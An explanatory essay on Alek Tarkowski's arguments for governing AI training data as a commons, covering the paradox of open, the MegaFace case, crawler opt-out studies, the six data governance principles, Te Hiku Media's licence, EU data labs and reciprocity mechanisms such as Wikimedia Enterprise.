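# Alek Tarkowski on data commons and data governance for open source AI

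## Why open licences stopped being enough

Alek Tarkowski is a Polish sociologist who argues that society should treat the data behind artificial intelligence as a commons, sharing it widely under rules that protect the people and institutions it comes from. He is strategy director of Open Future, a European think tank he founded with Paul Keller in 2020, as he writes in *About me*. According to his Open Future staff profile, *Alek Tarkowski*, he also co-founded Creative Commons Poland in 2005, sat on the board of Creative Commons from 2021 to 2024 and advised Poland's prime minister on strategy. His white paper *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (2025) appeared in partnership with the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software.

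Training data is the text, images, recordings or other material from which an AI model learns. Much of it comes from the web, where most material belongs to someone and copying it normally requires the owner's permission. An open licence gives everyone that permission in advance. The owner attaches a standard text to the work, and anyone may then copy, change and share it on the stated conditions, usually that they credit the author. Creative Commons, a non-profit, launched the best-known set of open licences in 2002. Open data is data that anyone may use, change and share, either under an open licence or because it is in the public domain, where copyright does not apply. Some licences add a copyleft (or share-alike) condition, which requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to release it on the same terms. Others bar commercial use. Strictly speaking, a work with that restriction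 is not open, though Tarkowski and many others count it as openly licensed.

A commons is a resource that a group of people shares and looks after, with rules about who may use it and how. Wikipedia is a digital example. Tarkowski uses "data commons" to mean data shared in the public interest under rules that a community or trusted institution sets and maintains. His use of the term includes open data, which has very few rules, and his work on AI is largely about when so few rules are enough.

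### The paradox of open

Tarkowski's doubts predate the boom in generative AI. In March 2021 he and Keller published *The Paradox of Open*, the essay that introduced Open Future. It starts from the early 2000s, when publishers and entertainment companies controlled access to culture and knowledge, and activists reasoned that free access would spread power as well as information. Information later became plentiful, and a handful of online platforms came to control how people find, share and profit from it. An open licence makes material easier for anyone to exploit for any purpose, but a company with data centres has far more means than a schoolteacher of turning that material into something valuable. Keller and Tarkowski conclude that under these conditions open resources mostly add to the power of those best equipped to use them, and that openness alone offers little protection against abuse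 of that power.

The other half of the paradox is that free reuse remains one of the strongest challenges to companies' and states' exclusive control of information. Wikipedia, free software and open access publishing all depend on it. Keller and Tarkowski therefore want to keep openness but protect it against abuse.

Replies to the essay criticised it from opposite sides. James Boyle, in *Misunderestimating openness*, imagined disillusioned free-speech campaigners who notice that the rich own the presses and propose "free-ish" speech instead. The parody identifies a real gap in the essay's argument, because even if the powerful gain most from a freedom, everyone else may still be worse off with less of it. Balázs Bodó, in *Beyond the fetish of open*, thought the essay too gentle. He argued that platforms had turned open resources into knowledge, power and capital without having to contribute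 anything back, and suggested that it may be time to abandon openness as a goal in itself. Open Future reported in *Paradox of Open Redux* (2023) that open activists remained divided over what to do about imbalances of power. The original essay does not measure who gains how much, and it leaves open whether rules can restrain the strongest users without also putting off the weakest.

### Photographs that became face recognition data

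Open Future then chose face recognition as a concrete case for testing the essay's argument, as it explained in *Launch of the AI_Commons white paper* (2022). Tarkowski wrote the resulting report, *AI_COMMONS* (2023), with Zuzanna Warso, Open Future's director of research.

The photo-sharing site Flickr opened in 2004 and soon offered its users Creative Commons licences. By 2014 they had applied these licences to almost 400 million photographs. That year researchers from Yahoo, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the CIA, among others, gathered about a quarter of these photographs into a data set called YFCC100M. According to *MegaFace* (Harvey, 2021), part of the Exposing.ai project on face data sets, it was a general collection of 99.2 million photographs and 800,000 videos. Tarkowski and Warso instead describe it as 100 million photographs of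 people.

In 2015 researchers at the University of Washington used YFCC100M to build MegaFace, a set of 4,753,320 faces of 672,057 people, taken from 3,311,471 photographs. They released it the following year, and it became a standard benchmark for companies selling face recognition. The New York Times found that Northrop Grumman, ByteDance and the Chinese surveillance company Megvii had downloaded it. Harvey, who cites the newspaper's finding, also found requests from Europol and the Turkish police. In *Creative Commons Biometrics*, a study commissioned by Open Future, Harvey (2022) traces IBM's Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million images, to YFCC100M as well. CBS News reported that IBM considered its set more balanced than earlier ones, which may have contained too many white and male faces. But some Flickr users were dismayed, as Creative Commons acknowledged in its 2019 statement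 *Use and Fair Use*.

It is unclear whether any of this broke the licences. Harvey found that 69% of the MegaFace photographs carried a licence that barred commercial use. All the photographs' licences required credit to the photographer, and the data set gave none. Tarkowski and Warso write that the case seemed to involve no breach of licence conditions, yet they also report Harvey's evidence of missing credits and disregarded limits on commercial use. Some experts they interviewed thought the question was irrelevant. If fair use in the United States, or a European copyright exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections), already allows the copying, a developer does not need the licence and can ignore its conditions.

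The larger gap lay outside copyright. On Flickr, the photographer chooses the licence without needing a signature from the person in the picture. The idea that the photographer asked first is, in the report's words, "frequently legal fiction". A copyright licence also does not settle whether people have agreed to take part in research, how they could withdraw from a data set they have never heard of, or what an army or a police force may do with the finished system. University ethics committees, whose standards come largely from biomedicine, were poorly equipped to handle these questions. Tarkowski and Warso call the result a "governance vacuum". At a San Francisco workshop, someone asked who had failed to deal with these problems and was told that everyone had.

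They recommend treating copyright as a minimum and adding other rules: privacy law, research ethics, community norms and more specific conditions of access. They ask Creative Commons and the photo platforms to display guidance on privacy more prominently. They want better standards for old data sets and a closer look at withdrawing them. Withdrawal has limits, since copies and derivatives of MegaFace still existed after the original was withdrawn. They give priority to creating new data sets that are well governed from the start and still openly accessible, because without them only large corporations can afford to develop AI.

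Because a face identifies a person in a way that an encyclopedia article does not, the case is strong evidence about privacy but much weaker evidence about how training a model on their work affects writers and artists.

### How far attitudes have shifted

Tarkowski calls the growing use of robots.txt files to block crawlers the clearest sign of a changed attitude towards open sharing. A robots.txt file is a short text on a website in which the owner names the automated crawlers that should stay away from some or all of its pages, though compliance is voluntary. It is the most common preference signal, a machine-readable statement of whether and how others may use material for AI training.

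Tarkowski's source is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), an audit of 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three large training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The researchers recovered monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from a web archive, covering January 2016 to April 2024. They counted tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, and classed a site's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt file completely shut out at least one crawler from a list of AI developers and web archives. Between mid-2023 and April 2024, the restricted share of the three collections rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%. Among the largest and best-maintained sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. The jump in robots.txt blocks came directly after OpenAI and Google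 introduced separate names for their AI crawlers, so it probably reflects a new means of refusing as well as a new wish to refuse.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. The figure was 25.2% for the top thousand sites and 34.2% in a separate sample of news outlets. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked it, compared with 3.7% of those rated low.

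Few ordinary websites opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and found that between 0.70% (Germany) and 3.82% (the Czech Republic) had opted out. Many of their owners had not made that choice themselves, because default settings of web platforms and hosting companies produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. When a vendor switched the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves. The overall opt-out rates are probably too low, because Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, a public web archive that rarely includes sites that block its crawler. A random sample of Slovak domains suggested that the list missed about a third of that country's opt-outs.

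The three studies count different things (tokens, popular sites, national webs), so their figures cannot be combined into one trend. Together, they support a narrower claim than Tarkowski's. Many large publishers have refused access to AI crawlers, but a small online shop's signal may reflect only its software supplier's choice.

In February and March 2024, Open Future also ran an online exercise with Creative Commons and the Latin American organisation Fundación Karisma. In it, 265 people from more than 40 countries cast 13,327 votes on 140 short statements, most of them written by participants. Hong and Tarkowski (2024) report in *Alignment Assembly on AI and the Commons* that 72% rejected the idea that any restriction on sharing, even an ethical one, goes against the spirit of "open". Some 63% saw generative AI as exploiting creators. Only 48% agreed that the law must allow non-commercial,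 public-interest training on copyrighted works, an exception of the kind open advocates had long campaigned for, and about a third were unsure.

The voting software sorted the 211 most active participants into two groups. The larger group, 74%, wanted regulation to protect the commons and limit corporate interests. The other 26% were closer to the traditional view of open sharing and thought copyright was the wrong tool for regulating AI. About half of the self-described AI experts were in this smaller group, compared with a fifth of those who claimed only some understanding. Hong and Tarkowski caution that the sample is not representative, and a single survey cannot show change over time. Still, 61% of the participants who gave information about themselves regularly published under open licences, so the objections to unrestricted sharing came largely from people who practise it.

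### Abundant, scarce and exploited

Tarkowski describes the resulting problem as a paradox of availability. Data is abundant, since developers have built most recent generative models on the open web. It is also scarce, since those models gain an advantage from proprietary data that outsiders cannot get, and developers who limit themselves to openly shared collections have comparatively little to use. Meanwhile, people who share data see a few companies collect most of the value, and some respond by withholding their data. Stefaan Verhulst, a scholar of data governance, calls this a "data winter". *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) had already described this combination of shortage and exploitation and proposed six principles for managing data sets in response.

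The white paper attributes the problem to weak incentives to share, too little public investment and a lack of means to control reuse. It also acknowledges a dilemma, because a community that restricts its data to keep out free riders shrinks the pool for everyone, including similar communities.

Data is scarce mainly because access to it is limited. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no decline in the share of text rated highly educational in FineWeb, a widely used collection of filtered English web text. That share averaged 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% since. Tarkowski distinguishes four kinds of data, which differ in what a developer may obtain and on what terms.

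| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open data | Anyone may access, use and share it, typically under an open licence or because it is in the public domain | OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers build |
| Public data | Anyone can reach it without logging in or asking permission | Common Crawl |
| Obtainable data | A user can acquire it through a specific step, such as a licensing deal, a subscription or a request | ImageNet, a collection of labelled images |
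| Unshareable non-public data | Privacy law, a contract or proprietary rights prevent its holder from sharing it | Confidential patient records |

The first three examples are Tarkowski's. He gives none for the fourth kind, though he later says that specialised institutions should look after health data. The difference between the first two rows matters most in practice, because a page that anyone can read may still be under copyright or contain personal details.

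The white paper grew out of a workshop in Paris on 10 and 11 October 2024. The software company Linagora hosted the workshop, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded it. About twenty experts attended, from organisations including the Mozilla Foundation, Creative Commons and Common Crawl. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Data and Open Source AI*, the meeting was held because the organisation had found data governance to be an unresolved issue while drafting its definition of open source AI. Participants focused more on open and public data than on the other two kinds. Tarkowski wrote the paper, which credits 17 co-designers, including Keller. It was published on 22 January 2025 with the subtitle *Enabling Responsible and Systemic Access*, though some OSI pages have "Systematic" instead of "Systemic".

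## What it means to govern training data as a commons

The white paper builds on the account of commons governance that Tarkowski and Warso had published ten months earlier, in March 2024. They use "commons-based data set" to mean either a data set compiled from the digital commons, such as a collection of Wikipedia articles, or one that its keepers manage by commons rules, whatever its source. Their example of commons management is Dolma, a text collection from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, although parts of it are not openly available. A data set can meet the first definition but not the second, as when a company downloads Wikipedia and keeps its cleaned-up copy secret.

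Someone who publishes open data attaches a licence and largely gives up control over how the data is used. The owner of proprietary data alone decides who may use it and at what price. Under stronger forms of commons governance, a group or trusted institution continues to apply shared rules. Tarkowski and Warso prefer open data where it is enough, but elsewhere they accept gated access, in which users must first register, apply or accept conditions.

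They identify copyright and privacy as the main limits on how openly someone can share a data set, and sort data sharing into four typical cases:

| | Open | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of voice recordings | UK Biobank, biomedical data for health research |
| Non-personal data | Wikimedia, meaning Wikipedia and its sister projects | HathiTrust, library books that researchers may analyse by computer |

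Personal data can therefore be open. Volunteers who record sentences for Common Voice know what the recordings are for, unlike the people in the Flickr photographs.

### The six principles

Each of Tarkowski and Warso's six principles can conflict with at least one of the others.

1. *Share as much as possible while maintaining necessary restrictions.* The keeper of a data set works out what openness would achieve and whom it could harm. Material can enter the set because it has an open licence, because it is in the public domain or because a copyright exception allows its use. A gate then lets the keeper see who is using it. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data sets, some users must provide credentials before they can download. Finland's health data authority, Findata, is stricter: researchers apply for a permit and receive aggregated data in a secure online environment.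 This protects patients, but outsiders cannot check the records and must trust the authority's description of them.

2. *Be transparent about the data and provide documentation.* This applies to every data set, however closed. The keeper records where the data came from and how people collected, cleaned and labelled it. A good example is the datasheet that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published for the Pile, a text collection of 825 gibibytes. It covers the collection's purpose, contents, funders and possible uses. Documentation can conflict with privacy, since a precise description of a small group's records may reveal who is in them.

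3. *Respect the choices of data subjects and content creators.* People should have a say in whether their information or work becomes training data, and they may want to allow one use and refuse another. In the EU, anyone who processes personal data needs consent or another recognised legal basis, and copyright owners can opt out of text and data mining. The CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility, ethics) extend the idea to whole peoples. Tarkowski and Warso do not treat choice as absolute. EU law allows academic researchers to mine works whose owners have opted out, so in that case sharing takes priority over the creator's wishes.

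4. *Protect the commons.* Those who profit from a shared resource should give something back, and those who maintain it deserve fair treatment. Without support for volunteers, only people with money and spare time can take part. Paid data labellers need decent wages. Copyleft licences used to secure some return, but their conditions may not carry over to a model trained on the data, so Tarkowski and Warso want new mechanisms. Any condition of this kind also narrows sharing.

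5. *Ensure data set quality.* The keeper looks for bias and illegal content, and separates human work from AI output, which can degrade models trained on it. Labels help with this, and the art site DeviantArt has required them for AI-generated images since 2023. Quality can conflict with consent. In the white paper, Tarkowski concedes that large-scale opt-outs can bias data sets that are meant to be representative. The high rate of blocking among reliable news outlets illustrates the danger.

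6. *Establish trusted institutions and ensure community engagement.* An institution runs the data set, and the people with a stake in it take part in decisions. The community's decision can override an individual's, for instance when it refuses a use that one contributor would welcome.

In a later talk, *A data pathway to building public AI*, Tarkowski makes community engagement a separate principle. He no longer lists protection of the commons as one, but gives it as a reason for gated access. Neither version has a general rule for settling conflicts between principles, so the institution and its community have to settle them case by case. This makes the sixth principle the most important in practice.

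### Te Hiku Media's Māori recordings

Tarkowski and Warso's example of communal control is Te Hiku Media, a charity in the far north of New Zealand that began in 1990 as a Māori broadcaster. Five Māori tribes, or iwi, own it collectively, according to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024). Its archive holds more than 30 years of digitised recordings, including about 1,000 hours of Māori speakers, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. The charity used this archive and additional clips it requested to build software that transcribes spoken Māori.

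Te Hiku Media's licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori concept of guardianship. Tarkowski and Warso describe the licence as a combination of open sharing and communal control, but its text strongly favours control. In the version for the Kaituhi tool, Te Hiku argues that simply opening its tools, data and knowledge to everyone would expose Māori to a digital form of colonisation. The licence forbids using Kaituhi to build Māori data sets or language models. Under the first principle, Te Hiku lets others use its tools, but not to build rival ones.

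Te Hiku Media's transparency is mainly for contributors. In the terms for its pronunciation app, Rongo, it says it may use the recordings that users share to improve its models and support Māori-led research on pronunciation. An outside researcher would need far more detail to check the data for bias. On choice, The Spinoff reports that all the material came with full consent and that contributors keep ownership. But Shedlock, an interviewee in the same article, calls individual ownership of data a very Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea, because knowledge about a family or tribe belongs to many people. On that view, consent from each speaker would not be enough.

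To protect the commons, the licence prohibits the use of Te Hiku's tools for discrimination and surveillance. Te Hiku's 2024 collaboration with RNZ, the public broadcaster, similarly barred anyone from making money from access to the recordings or reusing them beyond the agreed purpose. The partners also planned to review how well the tools handled dialects and names that are no longer in use, a check that a general web scrape is unlikely to include. The Institute of Directors' *Future-proofing te reo with data science* gives the transcription software's accuracy as 92% and, citing Time magazine, reports that it outperformed similar attempts by large international technology companies.

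Te Hiku is also the trusted institution, and its owners, five tribes, are an identifiable community. But they are only part of the Māori people, and the Māori language is legally a treasure of the Māori people as a whole (Kukutai, 2024). On its face, the ban on building language models with Kaituhi applies equally to Māori developers from elsewhere. It is debatable who should decide, even in this unusually clear case.

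### Stewards and a wider circle

A data steward is a person or institution that prepares and maintains data, manages access to it and protects the interests of those behind it. Tarkowski and Warso give this work to a trusted institution, which also grants and refuses permissions, monitors use, enforces licences and deals with material whose licences are incompatible. It also finds the money, staff and computing power, and negotiates with AI developers on the contributors' behalf. The Wikimedia Foundation fills this role for Wikipedia, while volunteer editors write the articles and develop many of the rules.

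The community may be the contributors to a data set or the people who hold rights in it. Where neither group is easy to define, Tarkowski and Warso define the community as the people with a stake in the data and its use. For a web scrape, that could be almost anyone who has written something online, and Tarkowski and Warso do not explain how such a group would make decisions. A project's membership also affects the data. More than 1,000 experts took part in BigScience, the year-long collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, and assembled 1.6 terabytes of text in 49 languages. The project did not cover more languages mainly because it lacked members who spoke them.

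In the 2025 white paper, Tarkowski presents the wider programme as two "paradigm shifts", one of which is from open data alone to data commons. Advocates of openness used to ask whether an owner could make a data set open. Tarkowski wants them to ask how much of it people can share, and with what restrictions, so that material unsuited to an open licence is not withheld entirely. This approach covers all four kinds of data, from open to unshareable.

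The other shift is from the needs of AI developers to those of everyone involved. Tarkowski writes that developers tend to see any text as a supply of tokens. A librarian or a language community has other purposes for the same material, and may reasonably refuse to supply it. He wants obligations and benefits divided fairly among those who collect, curate or look after data, those who appear in it, those who train AI on it, and the general public. He treats sharing data as a goal in itself, with AI training as one use among several. This approach is also practical, because much of the material that developers still lack is in libraries, archives and research institutions, whose staff have decades of experience in sharing collections and little reason to cooperate with people who ignore their rules.

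The paper then names six areas for work: data preparation, preference signals and licensing, data stewards, environmental sustainability, reciprocity and compensation, and public policy. Data preparation includes tracing where data came from and removing personal details before release, since fixing problems later damages trust. Tarkowski also suggests that collective bodies, similar to the societies that manage musicians' rights, could pursue breaches of licence conditions, which few individual contributors could afford to do.

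### Data labs in European policy

The European Commission is equipping a network of public supercomputers, the AI Factories, for AI work. Its Data Union Strategy of November 2025 adds data labs to them. The labs will pool, clean and label data, disguise personal details and advise firms on EU law, with a focus on small companies, according to Luxinnovation's *Policy Watch Data Union Strategy*.

In *European Public AI*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) want the labs to become public stewards of a European data commons. The labs would set clear terms of access, govern the data together with the communities concerned and use licences that favour the public interest. Otherwise, they warn, the labs could become service hubs for private startups. As a disappointing precedent, they cite the 14 "data spaces" in which the Commission invested €336 million between 2021 and 2024. Organisations in a given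 sector share data voluntarily in these spaces, which did not guarantee anyone access to data and have not met AI developers' needs. In his talk, Tarkowski adds that the main users of shared data sets should be developers of public and open source models. If they are not, either large companies take most of the benefit or access has to be restricted so tightly that the public gains little.

In January 2026 the Commission asked for evidence on a planned "Open Digital Ecosystems Strategy" and received more than 1,600 responses. In Open Future's *European Open Digital Ecosystems and Digital Commons* (2026), Tarkowski and his colleague Aditya Singh report that a significant group of respondents wanted the strategy to cover data and other shared resources as well as software. The Commission published it on 3 June as the "Open Source Strategy". Two weeks later, in Open Future's *Beyond Open Source*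 (2026), Tarkowski and Singh criticised it for leaving out commons other than code, such as Wikimedia, OpenStreetMap and scientific data sets. They argue that Europe is funding open source models, and that without a matching effort on data these models could be capable but dependent on data outside European control. They again call for public data labs as stewards, and for confirmation that the EU's text and data mining exceptions cover AI training.

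The criticism fairly describes the strategy's scope. The first two indicators in the annex to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) count funding calls and projects that involve open source software or open models. But Tarkowski and Singh acknowledge that the Commission already had a separate data strategy, so their complaint is largely that the Commission failed to connect the two.

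The largest commitment since then has been to computing. In July 2026 the EU announced plans to invest €10 billion in seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, as ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported. In April, EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's supercomputing partnership, had invited bids by 23 June for a project to link the labs and coordinate the AI Factories. ERA Portal Austria (2026) puts the EU's contribution at up to €12.5 million over three years and says the project is to provide a European supply of open web data. The Data Union Strategy also includes about €100 million for data spaces, a hundredth of the gigafactory sum. Linking the labs should make data easier to obtain, but it would not by itself give communities a say in how the labs use it.

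### How much the concept excludes

Tarkowski's idea of a data commons ranges from Wikipedia, which anyone may copy, to health records that only approved researchers can use. In the white paper he says that, broadly, it covers any approach that opposes concentrated power and the extraction of value. The idea excludes data that a company hoards for its own profit and scraped collections that nobody documents or maintains. It does not clearly exclude a well-run government archive. Findata, for example, is a state authority that issues permits, and calling its records a commons adds little to calling them a public service.

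Tarkowski's colleagues Warso, Singh and Keller (2025) use a narrower definition in *A Strategic Agenda for Digital Commons*. It requires production, ownership and governance to be distributed and communal, with rules that prevent exclusive use or profit. Wikipedia meets that standard and Te Hiku comes close. HathiTrust is a partnership of research libraries, which control it collectively, but Tarkowski and Warso describe no role for the books' authors or readers. Dolma is an even weaker case. Tarkowski and Warso state that it follows commons principles, but the only mechanism they describe is the gated access through which the Allen Institute shared it, and they name no one outside the institute who had a say. On that evidence, Dolma was responsibly managed data from a single organisation. The white paper praises Common Crawl as a model of stewardship, which raises a similar doubt, and one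 of the paper's co-designers, Thom Vaughan, represented Common Crawl.

The six principles are more useful as a checklist than as a definition of a commons. Most of them describe good management, which a company or a ministry could practise alone. Only the requirement of community engagement distinguishes a commons from data that a single owner manages conscientiously, and Tarkowski and Warso define that requirement more loosely than the other five.

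Tarkowski acknowledges that few data trusts, data cooperatives and similar schemes exist in practice, and that even fewer have grown successfully. He also sees little difference between gated sharing and closed ownership, since a system of permissions can shrink the commons it is supposed to protect. Open licences spread because they were simple and standard, whereas commons rules often seem complicated. He proposes finding a few mechanisms simple enough for others to copy, but he does not yet have a list of them.

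The GovLab's *The Data Commons Landscape* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence. Over six months, researchers at this American data governance centre collected 60 examples of what they call collectively governed data ecosystems that support AI development. Almost 40% were meant for use worldwide, and 21 served countries in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. About a third dealt with culture, language and preserving knowledge, and most contained text. Only 13 were set up specifically to advance AI, which fits Tarkowski's view that data sharing has purposes other than AI.

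The collection is not a representative sample, because the researchers searched only in English and acknowledge that they probably missed projects in other languages. They also have a stake in the idea, since the GovLab funds new data commons and Verhulst, who works there, helped design Tarkowski's white paper. Their analysis counts regions, subjects and data types, but has no figures on who makes the decisions in these projects, how many people use the data or how many similar projects have failed. It therefore cannot settle Tarkowski's doubts about growth.

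## How those who profit from shared data could give back

Reciprocity is the requirement that those who gain from a shared resource give something back to sustain it. It differs from consent, which determines whether a use is allowed, and from compensation, which pays a particular owner for a particular use. For example, a company that helps fund Wikipedia's servers is reciprocating, even if no editor is paid. Buying a newspaper's archive compensates the publisher but does not help sustain the commons.

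In the white paper, Tarkowski describes preference signals such as robots.txt as a way to limit AI training, whereas reciprocity changes what returns to the commons while people go on sharing. He sees the two as complementary. The signals need a finer vocabulary, because crawlers visit websites for many reasons besides AI training, and it is unclear how anyone could enforce the signals. Even if every crawler obeyed them, they would reduce the commons' losses without returning anything to it.

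Those who profit from shared data can give back in ways other than money. The white paper cites proposals by the Open for Good Alliance for avoiding exploitation of communities in the Global South. These proposals include access to computing power, help with curating data, and support for models that run on modest hardware.

### Why copyleft may not survive training

Copyleft has been the open movement's main tool for reciprocity. Wikipedia's text, for example, carries a Creative Commons share-alike licence. That condition binds an AI developer only if the developer needs the licence to train on the text, the trained model counts as an adaptation, and the developer releases the model publicly.

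Whether a developer needs the licence depends on the country. In the EU, companies can use the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive. According to Open Future's *Publishing cultural heritage in the age of AI* (2025), which Keller wrote for the Europeana Foundation, the exception covers any lawfully accessible work unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. A company can therefore train on share-alike text without relying on the licence, unless the owner has opted out. But Keller notes that no standard for opt-outs is widely respected, and that it is uncertain how far EU rules reach companies outside the EU.

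The United States has no equivalent exception, so courts decide case by case whether a use is fair. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use. The judge in Anthropic's case did not extend this to pirated copies that the company kept in a permanent library, and the judge in Meta's case stressed that the authors suing Meta had offered little evidence of harm to their market. In February 2025, a judge in Delaware had rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which used Thomson Reuters material to train a legal search tool. Dave Hansen's *Library and Archives 101*, an essay for Authors Alliance, an American non-profit that promotes access to knowledge, describes the results of dozens of AI copyright cases as mixed.

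If the developer does need the licence, the next question is whether the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are an adaptation of the licensed work. Under the Creative Commons licence, an adaptation is a modified version of a work that would require the owner's permission under copyright law. Weights are not obviously a modified version of any one article, but models do memorise some passages. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court, a court of first instance, held that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were copies that the mining exception did not cover. That reasoning could help the owner of a memorised text, but it does not make the whole model an adaptation of that text.

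Even if it did, the share-alike condition applies only when someone shares the adaptation with the public. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells answers has not shared the weights. An answer that closely reproduces a passage might carry the passage's licence, but one that restates its facts in new words would not, because copyright does not protect facts. It is also hard to prove where an answer came from, since current techniques, according to Hansen, give only a probabilistic estimate of how much a training document influenced an output.

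Tarkowski concludes that copyleft might not be enforceable "across the AI stack" and that it is urgent to find out whether it still works. There is strong reason to doubt that it does, because a developer escapes the condition if any one of these links fails.

### Economic justice and the ways to pay

Tarkowski treats the return of value as a matter of economic justice rather than copyright compliance. A developer can respect every licence and still keep all the profit. Copyright gives no claim to the keepers of public domain books, or to a community whose language appears in thousands of recordings by different people. He wants communities to be able to secure a return collectively. But this approach has no licence to enforce, so someone must first create an obligation to pay.

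The white paper lists possible mechanisms but does not design them. The table sets out what each would involve in practice.

| Mechanism | Who would pay | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust or cooperative | Developers, on terms that the body negotiates for its members | Data that developers cannot simply scrape |
| Compulsory licence with remuneration | Developers, at a set rate, while owners lose the right to refuse | Legislation and reliable records of what developers used |
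| Tax or levy | AI companies, into a common fund | Legislation and a fair way to divide the money |
| Public procurement | Suppliers, who accept sharing conditions to win a government contract | Public buyers large enough to influence suppliers |
| Paid service | Heavy users, for convenient access to material that stays free | A service that is better than scraping |

Tarkowski says whoever designs such a mechanism should consider exceptions for non-profits, for public-interest uses such as research, and for community-driven open source development. The last exception would need careful drafting, because if releasing a model's weights were enough to qualify, a very large company could avoid payment by publishing a model it had built for its own commercial reasons.

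A levy fits the idea of economic justice best, because nobody has to trace a model's answer back to a particular text, and the fund could support libraries and volunteer projects as well as copyright owners. A compulsory licence fits less well because, although it would pay owners, it would take away their power to refuse, which Te Hiku Media considers essential.

Some communities are instead trying to build reciprocity into the licence. Open Future's *NOODL* (2026), a report commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, describes a licence developed in consultation with African language communities. The licence builds on Creative Commons licensing, but users' obligations depend on their region and economic circumstances, and those in the Global South get better terms. This addresses the complaint that open licences treat a global company and a local start-up alike. But to the extent that the licence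 relies on copyright, a developer who can train under a copyright exception could ignore its obligations too.

### A public model to complete the data

In their 2025 work on public AI, Tarkowski and his co-authors add that sharing data alone would mainly help the largest firms. They want governments to tie it to a "capstone" model, a capable, fully open source model built with public support. They apply the paradox of open to training data, arguing that each new open data set increases the lead of the companies that already have the most computing power and staff. A public model would let a school or small company benefit from the same data without training a model from scratch.

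The premise about computing power is convincing for the largest general-purpose models but less so for small ones. The white paper mentions InkubaLM-0.4B, a small model for five African languages. More recordings and texts in those languages would help such a project directly, whether or not a public flagship model existed.

Companies can also spread the benefits by letting others download the weights of their models. Tarkowski credits Meta and Mistral, which do this for some of their models, with a key role in the growth of open AI. But a company can change its policy, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-2 for anyone to download and then offered GPT-3 only through its own services. This risk is the best argument for a public alternative, provided that governments keep paying to update it.

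The largest firms would still gain if there were a capstone model, since they could use both the data and the model. But the model could give everyone else more, which is reason enough to want one. The stronger claim, that sharing data without such a model mainly helps the largest firms, needs evidence about who gains from open data sets.

### Wikimedia Enterprise

The white paper gives Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service of the Wikimedia Foundation, as an example of reciprocity. Wikipedia's content remains free for anyone to copy, but large users pay for structured data feeds, which are easier to work with than millions of crawled web pages. Keller quotes the Foundation's principle, "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not". The service therefore avoids the legal difficulties of copyleft.

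Hansen names Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity among the companies that receive the feeds, and *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that the Foundation also charges Google. In its review of 2025, Wikimedia Enterprise highlights smaller partners such as the search engine Ecosia and the AI developer Pleias. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, has free access.

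In the 2024–25 financial year, Wikimedia Enterprise had revenue of $8.3 million, up 148% from the year before, and expenses of $4.4 million. It had repaid the Foundation's initial investment within four years of launching. Large companies will evidently pay for a convenient version of something they could copy for free. But the revenue was only 4% of the Foundation's total, and the surplus of $3.9 million was about 2%.

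The service has not solved the Foundation's problem with crawlers either. Hansen reports that AI crawlers had raised Wikipedia's bandwidth costs by roughly 50% since 2024, while fewer people were viewing its pages. In December 2026 the Foundation still cited the cost of automated traffic when it asked readers for money, according to International Business Times UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026). Critics asked why an organisation with $328 million in assets needed donations.

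AI may also draw some readers away from Wikipedia. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports a University of Washington finding that Google's AI-written summaries reduced visits from search to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the measure. If the finding is right, payments for data feeds don't fully make up for the loss, because people who never visit the site are unlikely to become editors or donors.

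### Conditional access to heritage collections

Keller's December 2025 paper extends this approach to libraries, museums and archives. Tarkowski commented on a draft, but the proposal is Keller's. It relies on conditional access, where terms differ between users. For example, access could be free for researchers and paid for large companies.

Keller assumes that anything a museum puts online will end up in training data. Developers usually copy a collection once and reuse it for several models. AI systems already in use may fetch the same page repeatedly to answer questions, which creates a lasting load on the server. Blocking all bots would also hurt people who use AI tools to find and analyse the collections.

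He therefore proposes different terms for three kinds of access. Individual items would stay fully open. Programmatic access, through which software queries a collection, would be available to everyone on the same terms, with registration and volume limits. Bulk access, the download of a whole collection, would be free for researchers and other non-commercial users, while commercial users would help cover the cost of digitising and preparing the data.

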